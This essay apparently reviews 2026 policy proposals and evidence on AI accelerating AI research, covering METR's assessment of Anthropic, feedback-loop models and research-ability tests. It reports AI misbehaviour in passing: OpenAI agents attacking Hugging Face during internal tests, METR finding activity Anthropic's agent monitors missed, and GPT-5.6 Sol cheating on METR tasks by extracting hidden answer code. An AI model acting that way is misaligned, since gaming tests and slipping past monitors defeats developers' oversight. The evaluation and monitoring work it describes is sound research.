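Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) develop this view in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Their 6 August paper responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help create the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter assumes that companies are close to fully automating their research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow down would help. Fist and colleagues find some empirical support for the first claim, but only limited evidence that automation was already speeding up AI progress. They think the other two claims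 rest more on qualitative arguments, which they cannot rule out.

They respond with 23 measures that they expect to be worthwhile even if the danger never arrives. They also want to prevent a panic. If automation caused visible harm before governments had prepared, voters might demand something crude, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also take computing power away from every other use of AI. According to a later version of the paper on the Institute for Progress website, New York has already paused permits for the largest new data centres.

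### What the Institute for Progress wants the government to build

The paper asks Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for that sum, or about $457,000 per employee, including computing costs. The cost of recent work supports treating the figure as a minimum. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI used $400,000 of AI processing, and a hundred like it would take nearly half the budget for processing alone.

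The think tank cares more about CAISSI's freedom to act than about its size. It wants CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, to post staff inside frontier developers, and to sign contracts that support companies' security and safety research. The paper does not specify whether a company could refuse the postings. The contracts are riskier because CAISSI might later have to evaluate a developer's monitoring system that it had paid for.

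Other agencies would handle the risks they know best and rely on CAISSI for technical advice. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would handle biological risks, and the Treasury would handle financial ones. The Department of Commerce, where CAISSI sits, would lead on frontier AI technology. President Trump has since put the director of national intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which gives the intelligence agencies a larger role than they have in this plan.

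The Institute for Progress wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to set up a joint organisation that collects information on Chinese regulators, AI companies and chip makers, and warns senior officials of imminent risks. This information matters because American officials cannot judge the drawbacks of a limit at home unless they know how far Chinese companies have automated their own research. The three agencies would also help American developers guard against spies. A foreign state that stole a model capable of doing AI research could use it to automate its own research, and the think tank says developers cannot currently prevent such a theft by a well-resourced state.

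The plan is weaker on what American companies must disclose. Besides calling on Congress to impose general reporting duties, it endorses the reporting rules in the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill of June 2026 that would cover an internal model once it had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. Those rules address the use of AI to build AI much more directly than anything in the state laws. But the Institute for Progress would let companies decide whether to publish the figures that best reveal the extent of automation, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI, or how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The Cambridge paper recommends that policymakers consider making companies disclose similar figures. Without them, CAISSI might have trouble finding the strong evidence that the case for restraint depends on.

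### When pacing would be justified

Fist and colleagues think "pacing" is too vague to be a policy, so they define it as a conditional plan. Officials would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power to other work, such as selling more of its existing AI, developing applications in fields like biology, or studying how to make automated research safer. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today.

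The Institute for Progress gives examples of possible thresholds without proposing any of them. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a major encryption standard. Another is an AI system designing a biological weapon that someone could make with cheap, commercially available equipment. A threshold might also depend on how much harm misaligned models had caused over a given period, or on how quickly new models were improving. A threshold based on harm is easier to recognise, but officials could act only after people had been harmed. One based on the speed of improvement could give earlier warning, but officials would have to decide what to measure, as they would with a legal speed limit.

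CAISSI would write the thresholds into guidelines after consulting developers, chip makers and outside evaluators such as METR. The guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs, and how a company could move its staff and chips to safer work and remain in business. The think tank neither argues that present conditions justify using such a plan nor asks companies to commit to one. It compares the exercise to planning for the "day after" explosive growth in capabilities. Crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider action, but the plan would not oblige a company to stop.

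Better defences outside the companies could raise the level of danger at which pacing becomes necessary. If hospitals and power companies could fix software flaws within hours, a model good at finding them would do less damage. The think tank proposes a three-year national effort to find and patch weaknesses in open-source code, and $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens early by sequencing genetic material from travellers, clinics and waste water.

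It also proposes lengthening the American lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months, so that the United States could be careful without falling behind. Tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, together with measures to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, might in the best case extend the lead to more than two years. Agreements with China are another possibility, and six of the 23 recommendations concern technology for verifying them.

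### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on resilience

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) focuses more on how society absorbs what AI developers produce than on the state's ability to monitor the developers. The essay, dated 10 November, announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL, which hopes to avoid two mistakes: expecting superintelligence to remove every obstacle to change, and treating present institutions as fixed and trying to make the technology fit them.

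Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients will not receive new treatments as quickly as enthusiasts predict. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could safely become faster, rather than accept the delay as defenders of the status quo would. They think the pace of change in society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities.

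The argument began in 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their reasoning that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so governments and organisations have many chances to intervene along the way. Kapoor and colleagues therefore see alignment as only one defence among many, and call resilience the most neglected. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) provide some support for this in *Load-Bearing*, where they find that the operators of critical American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks.

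The Institute for Progress also favours resilience, but it wants to keep the most capable models out of Chinese hands for as long as possible. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when an attacker has one. Their essay does not propose a threshold at which research should slow down.

Their theory fits hospitals better than AI companies. A developer can give its researchers a new agent the day it finishes training, without a clinical trial or regulatory approval, so the obstacles that slow AI's effects elsewhere barely slow them in AI research. The distinction between development and deployment also doesn't hold there. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, before OpenAI had released the model to anyone. The theory can account for this only if it counts a developer's internal use as deployment,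 and then developers are among the first institutions that need reform.

### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, a signatory of the White House Accord, doubts that there is much to prepare for. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to develop AI, and he wants companies to develop it "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*.

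Huang's first reason is that forecasts of catastrophe are unscientific. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when an interviewer raised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess". But Huang has also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). A lack of evidence doesn't justify that figure any more than it justifies Hinton's.

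Huang also says that alarmists have a terrible record. In *黄仁勋发声*, the Chinese journalist 龙 lists examples Huang gave at a conference in September, including predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years and write 90% of code within six to twelve months. The radiologist prediction was plainly wrong, since demand for radiologists has grown. The coding prediction has proved more accurate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recounts that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Huang also argues that the alarm itself does harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college.

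Huang says some people have turned the term "recursive self-improvement" into a weapon. In his view, it describes sensible engineering methods, such as training models on data that other models generated and letting them build up skills from experience. He argues that a company can use these methods internally as much as it likes because it still has to test the product before releasing it.

A company can get extraordinary results from ordinary methods by applying them quickly and repeatedly, so the description does little to settle how fast a loop could run. Testing before release also comes too late for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Huang seems to accept this when he talks about safety directly. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that he would close laboratories whose experiments were unsafe, and that he pointed to civil and criminal liability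 for agents that go rogue. He has also backed auditors, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). Before closing a laboratory, someone would have to discover that its experiment was unsafe, which takes the kind of expertise the Institute for Progress wants CAISSI to have.

### Whether new capacity would come too late

Unlike Huang, the two groups of researchers concede a good deal to people who fear fast self-improvement. The Institute for Progress says an acceleration could come quickly and with limited warning. In its most worrying scenarios, jumps in ability as large as the one Claude Mythos made in hacking would happen every week or even every day. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, although agents failed the first tests. They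 also grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

However, if warning is likely to be short, a government that waits for strong evidence may still be hiring when the evidence arrives. Under the Cambridge paper's central estimates, progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months. Congress could spend much of that time agreeing on a budget for CAISSI, which would then have to compete with AI companies for specialists and get them security clearances.

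Defences take longer still. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. The institute's patching programme would take three years. The institute says AI's hacking abilities have been doubling about every five months. At that rate, they would double about seven times before the programme ended. Protection against biological attack depends on factories and buildings, which take longer to change than code.

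In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay understates the urgency. The blogger adds that their own theory implies a worse problem, because organisations that are slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to build defences against it.

The Institute for Progress answers part of this objection well, since it wants the government to start building capacity now. A legal limit would need the same preparation, because inspectors would have to learn to recognise violations. But the institute's plan could leave officials with excellent evidence and no power to act on it, so Congress would have to write a law during the acceleration. Preparing limits in advance, an idea from the Cambridge paper, would save time, and CAISSI's thresholds could determine when the limits took effect. But a government could abuse such powers, and Fist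 and colleagues want to avoid any regulatory apparatus that invites misuse.

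## Is AI speeding up AI research, and by how much?

How long governments have to prepare depends on how fast AI research is accelerating. The best public evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. But the estimate covers only one company and has wide margins of error, and Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

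Most other published figures measure how much of the work AI does, or how much more staff produce with its help. Companies can easily collect these figures, but nobody can convert them directly into a rate of progress.

### Anthropic's three measures

The first of the measures Anthropic proposed in September 2026 is an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It then grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level.

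One instance of Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate instance assigned a level of automation. The levels, which come from the research group Epoch AI, run from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

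By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none was fully autonomous.

The rise may overstate the underlying change. If Claude was already collaborating on most tasks in the spring, many of them may have fallen just short of counting as AI-led, and a modest improvement could have moved them into that category at the same time. Another weakness is that a Claude model rates the tasks. If it overrates Claude's contribution, the index would be too high every month, so an outside evaluator should have people rate a sample of the same tasks and compare the results.

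The second measure covers oversight of agents and draws on two monitoring systems. One checks an agent's action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or more than 20,000 actions. The other system examines work that agents have finished. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, to people.

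A low blocking rate can mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor fails to detect it when they do. In March, METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors found activity that the monitors did not cover at all. Blocking rates are therefore most useful alongside the results of such attacks, which show how much a monitor misses.

The third measure is the division of computing power between AI development and safety research. Anthropic took its figures from one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. It cautions that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model, so the split does not show how much effort goes into safety. One week is also a short sample because the company's largest training runs start and stop, so officials would learn more from monthly figures.

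Anthropic expects all these numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. A government could use them to check whether such an agreement was having any effect, if someone other than the company did the counting.

### Code, staff surveys and OpenAI's computing power

Anthropic had also reported in June that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure is based on lines of code and doesn't account for their quality.

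METR's staff disagree about how much to infer from the code figure. In a July note, Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line is as good as before 2025 and no wordier. Others at METR reject either the assumptions or the conclusion. As of June, Anthropic's staff did not fully agree on whether Claude's code was as good as their own.

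In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had more serious doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to estimate how much AI helps them.

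OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The figure is hard to interpret without the starting share. Growth from 0.01% to 1% and growth from 0.5% to 50% are both 100-fold, but only the second would mean that OpenAI had reorganised its research around agents. Even then, the figure would show how much computing OpenAI uses for AI labour, which may differ from how much that labour achieves.

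The speed-up may also differ between companies because their models differ. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets a much smaller speed-up than its rivals because its models are worse at coding and machine learning research. It adds that DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models, in which case the speed-up could be much larger. DeepMind's October result fits the first guess better.

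### Why a share of the work is not a speed

Suppose a project takes 100 working days and AI takes over 26 of them. If AI does its part four times faster, those 26 days shrink to 6.5 and the project takes 80.5 days, so the team works about 1.24 times as fast. If AI does its part instantly, the other 74 days remain, and the team works 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, then:

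speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large *s* becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), a limit known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, so review has become the constraint.

It would be a mistake to conclude that AI cannot have sped up Anthropic's research by more than 35%, because the formula depends on assumptions that the company's figures do not meet:

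- **The fraction *p* is a share of time.** It must be the share of working time that the tasks would have taken without AI. A share of tasks will do only if all tasks take equally long.
- **The rest of the work is unchanged.** At Anthropic, AI also helps with most of the work it does not lead. If it made 90% of the work 2.25 times faster, the whole would go twice as fast.
- **AI creates no new work.** Checking its output takes time, which lowers the speed-up.
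- **The list of tasks stays the same.** AI also does things that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

When staff work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller amount. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an example in which engineers work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labour, and developing better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

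### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

METR's evaluators avoided these conversions by starting from the results of the research. If AI speeds up the whole research process, each new model should arrive sooner or improve more on the last. Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, Anthropic's models would have taken about two years to make the progress they made in one.

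The result depends partly on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's published estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when the company's recent internal models were added. From the public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not changed lastingly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic supplied the internal benchmark scores because METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. An evaluator who could run those models could check the scores that distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

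The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the data, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the rate has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

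The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks that benchmarks can score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports, without this condition, that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Nobody has shown that the models are improving twice as fast at work that is hard to specify or grade, such as deciding which research problem to pursue.

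The evaluators did not expect this answer, which is somewhat reassuring. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress has also sped up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the growth rate of the best score on its index rose by 90% in April 2024. That increase was about as large as the one METR measured, but it came before agents could write and run code on their own. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. METR's baseline period begins at around the same time, so the acceleration METR measured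 comes on top of the earlier one.

METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's faster progress. They tentatively estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old pace and would be at about 1.2 times without AI. If the figure for all developers is more accurate, AI has added only about 30% to the old pace.

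The 80% estimate is the weakest part of the assessment for readers, because the evidence for it is redacted. METR saw data on each stage of training, the company's own analyses of AI speed-up, and its forecasts for a future model, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of this evidence.

Anthropic's own statements had been moving in the same direction. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have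 informed readers better than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes two, so honest evaluators could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold even if they had all the records.

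### What a doubling implies about research labour

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. She reasons that if a large gain in labour produces only a small gain in progress, as in the engineering example, then doubling progress must take an enormous gain in labour.

Cotra first separates the contribution of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. If algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of past progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She widens the range to two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

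Cotra next reasons that if labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month just to keep up the new pace. She concludes that AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Staff at the company have informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

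These figures seem too high, or at least less certain than METR's. They depend heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour counted for 70% and computing power for 30%, the same reasoning would give an initial speed-up of about 2.7 to 4.8 times instead of four to nine. Amdahl's law also makes a tenfold speed-up hard to reach. If even a tenth of the work still takes people as long as before, AI would have to do the rest in no time at all. Anthropic said in June that Claude still had large gaps in judgement in choosing goals, which suggests that some of the work is hard to speed up. The staff reports agree with Cotra's estimate, but they have the same weaknesses as the surveys that METR criticised.

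Still, her basic point holds. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers' daily work must have changed by much more than a factor of two, and an evaluator who interviewed staff and read their project records should be able to see the change.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

If AI speeds up research, the pace may level off or keep rising. In the Cambridge paper's model, once AI does all the research, progress accelerates only if λ, the benefit of extra effort, is larger than β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find.

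AI does not yet do all the research, so the paper's estimates of the ratio λ/β describe a future situation. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led by a member of METR's staff, work out what the condition would be today. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI could drive without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

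1. **The return to research.** This is the percentage gain in the efficiency of algorithms from 1% more research effort. It plays the same role as λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year.
2. **The gain in research effort from better models.** This is the hardest of the three to measure.
3. **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** Past data on training suggest a value of about 6.5 if capability is measured on Epoch AI's index.

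Given the first and third numbers, the loop can sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5). Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at around 9%, based on the productivity gains that engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. They add that the 9% has been rising and that the condition could be met soon.

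This result is compatible with METR's. A loop with a strength below 1 still amplifies progress, as long as companies keep adding staff and chips. In the same model, a strength of 0.6 would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would without feedback, after which the pace would settle. A doubling at Anthropic could therefore occur whether or not a runaway acceleration was coming. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators would need repeated measurements to see whether the pace was still rising.

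The 0.6 figure is rough. If the return to research equals the Cambridge paper's average ratio of about 1.4, the product rises to 0.8, and with the highest central estimate, 1.9, it passes 1. The two papers define research effort differently, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that fairly small changes can reverse the answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent estimate that the efficiency of algorithms is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would also push the product above 1 if research effort had only tripled. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding computation suggests that effort may be growing much faster than that, which would mean a lower return for the same amount of progress.

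### The limit set by computing power

Many sceptics expect a shortage of chips to stop the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research. Experiments already take most of companies' research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI produced ten times as many ideas with the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

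How much limited computing power holds back AI research depends on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments. Better researchers waste fewer runs and can learn more from small tests before trying a large one. Economists have tried to estimate this trade-off from the prices of labour and chips, but their results were inconclusive. The supply of AI chips is also growing by about 3.3 times a year, so limited computing power is more likely to slow an acceleration than to stop it.

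Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could find out more by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve, possibly with AI agents replacing some staff to save money. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would gain almost nothing, computing power is already the limit. AISI or CAISSI could put these questions to every developer they work with, though managers' answers would be prone to the same errors as other staff surveys.

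Bottlenecks might also make the speedup temporary. AI helps most where it can easily check its results, for example when making code run faster on a given chip. But a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. Once AI has exhausted such gains, progress would slow again unless AI had begun to help with harder problems, such as designing new kinds of model. A year of rapid improvement is too short to rule out a later slowdown.

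METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is unfortunate because forecasts depend more on that analysis than on the estimate of current speed. Published research does not make up for the redaction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that in limited settings some systems can improve how they produce later improvements to themselves, but that no study has yet established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

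### Why experts read the same facts differently

Participants in the July 2025 Georgetown workshop repeatedly misunderstood one another because they had different models of how research works. Toner and colleagues describe four models. For each, the table below adds the signs that should appear in a company's records if that model is right.

| Model | What happens | Signs in a company's records |
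|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more kinds of work, and each gain speeds up the next | Staff do fewer kinds of work, and progress keeps accelerating even if computing power grows no faster |
| Fizzle | AI takes over the work, but further progress becomes too hard to find | AI's share keeps rising while each unit of research effort yields less |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some tasks but not others, such as devising new research programmes | Projects wait on the same few human tasks, and the overall pace levels off |
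| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution | Staff take on kinds of work that did not exist a year earlier, and hiring continues |

All four look alike in the early stages, with AI writing more code, staff reporting that they get more done, and benchmark scores going up. People who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can also both explain away evidence that seems to count against them. At the time of the workshop, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame the software that connected the model to the computer and expect a sudden improvement once someone fixed it.

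When AI automates a new task, someone who expects rapid progress will argue that this brings the next task closer. A sceptic will reply that AI has automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so faster progress on them only means that research reaches the next obstacle sooner. METR's result fits both accounts, because the doubling is in that kind of task. It should still make sceptics somewhat less doubtful, because it would be surprising for AI to double the pace of a whole company's research if Amdahl's law applied and people were still working at their old speed on the tasks that matter most.

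The most useful new evidence would be about the work that people still do. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how companies divide computing power between human-designed and AI-designed experiments. Because computing power is expensive, giving most of it to AI-designed experiments would show that a company trusted AI's research judgement. They also propose recording the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. A list of the new tasks staff had taken on in the past six months would help distinguish the expanding pie model from the other three.

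Companies could also report how much computing power they need to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount fell faster and faster, algorithms would be improving at an accelerating rate, whatever the benchmarks showed. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the same information, and for the breakdown of research spending that the Cambridge paper also calls for. They found no public data on what companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. Job cuts among junior engineers would be a weaker sign of acceleration, since rapid acceleration might leave staff with little to do long before the company changed its hiring.

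Participants at the workshop also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. Some thought it self-evident that an AI system good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, before it could design materials or run a business. Cunningham and colleagues call the second possibility a narrow acceleration. It would give governments time to act between the automation of research and its wider effects.

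Evaluators could look for such a gap by measuring how many examples each new model needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If each model built with heavy use of AI needed fewer examples than the last, abilities gained in AI research would probably spread quickly to other fields. If the number barely changed while coding and mathematics scores rose sharply, governments would have more time.

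## Can tests show what a model can do in AI research?

Evaluators need only the models to test research ability, whereas evidence on the pace of research comes mostly from inside the companies. Evaluators can give systems from several developers the same work and compare the results. Such tests now provide good evidence that models can do research when a computer can score the outcome. The evidence is weaker on whether models can choose a research problem or recognise a poor result, because few people have tested those skills and experts often disagree about the right answers.

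### How a research test works

An evaluator gives an agent a task, a computer environment with the tools a researcher would use, and a fixed amount of time and computing power. The evaluator then scores the agent's result and, in the better tests, compares it with what human experts achieved.

An August 2026 study of AI agents doing alignment research shows each step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. In the jailbreak task, the agents had to make a small model called Phi-4-mini refuse harmful requests that someone had disguised:

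1. Four agents survey the published research and write a summary for five research agents, which work in parallel.
2. Each research agent chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test questions or copies a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains Phi-4-mini for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
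4. A separate program attacks the trained model with three kinds of jailbreak: added strings of text, role-play and rewording. The agent gets the scores but never sees the test questions.
5. The agent posts its result on a shared leaderboard and tries again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each kind of jailbreak is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

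If Phi-4-mini resisted 40% of attacks before training and 70% afterwards, the method achieved half of the possible improvement. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares for the three kinds of jailbreak, which is the cube root of their product. A method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two kinds and nothing on the third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. Chen and colleagues also disqualify methods that clearly damage the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They then run a benchmark that the agents were not told about, to check that the improvement extends beyond the tests the agents practised on.

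The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest. A fairer baseline would let people run experiments too, but would be expensive. The researchers earned $150 an hour, whereas processing for an agent cost about $4 an hour.

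The agents did no better when they started from a human idea. In a smaller trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a frontier model. With only about 2,400 training examples, that version nearly matched the released version's scores on the ten faults. Anthropic did not test whether such improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. People had also chosen the faults and built the benchmarks, so the agents only had to meet a definition of success that they were given.

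### Earlier results and the time horizon

METR published an early test of this kind, RE-Bench, in November 2024. It compared models' results on research engineering problems with those from 71 attempts by human experts.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) proposed a measure that evaluators now use widely, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore fails about half of ten-hour tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then runs the model on the same tasks. The set contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Every task has a clear goal, which much real research lacks.

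AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used similar tasks. In addition to the hour-long software tasks on which success rose above 40%, AISI gave models simplified AI research tasks as part of a set that tested how well they work without human help. It ran each task ten times per model, and experts estimated how long the tasks would take a person. AISI warned that it might be underestimating the models' abilities because it often could not train them further for a test and did not give them as much computing power as they could use. The results cover models released up to October 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

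The later titles on AISI's list of publications, up to 26 October 2026, include no new results on AI research tasks. Most of AISI's capability results from 2026 are about hacking.

METR has tried to test newer models, with mixed success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

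| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

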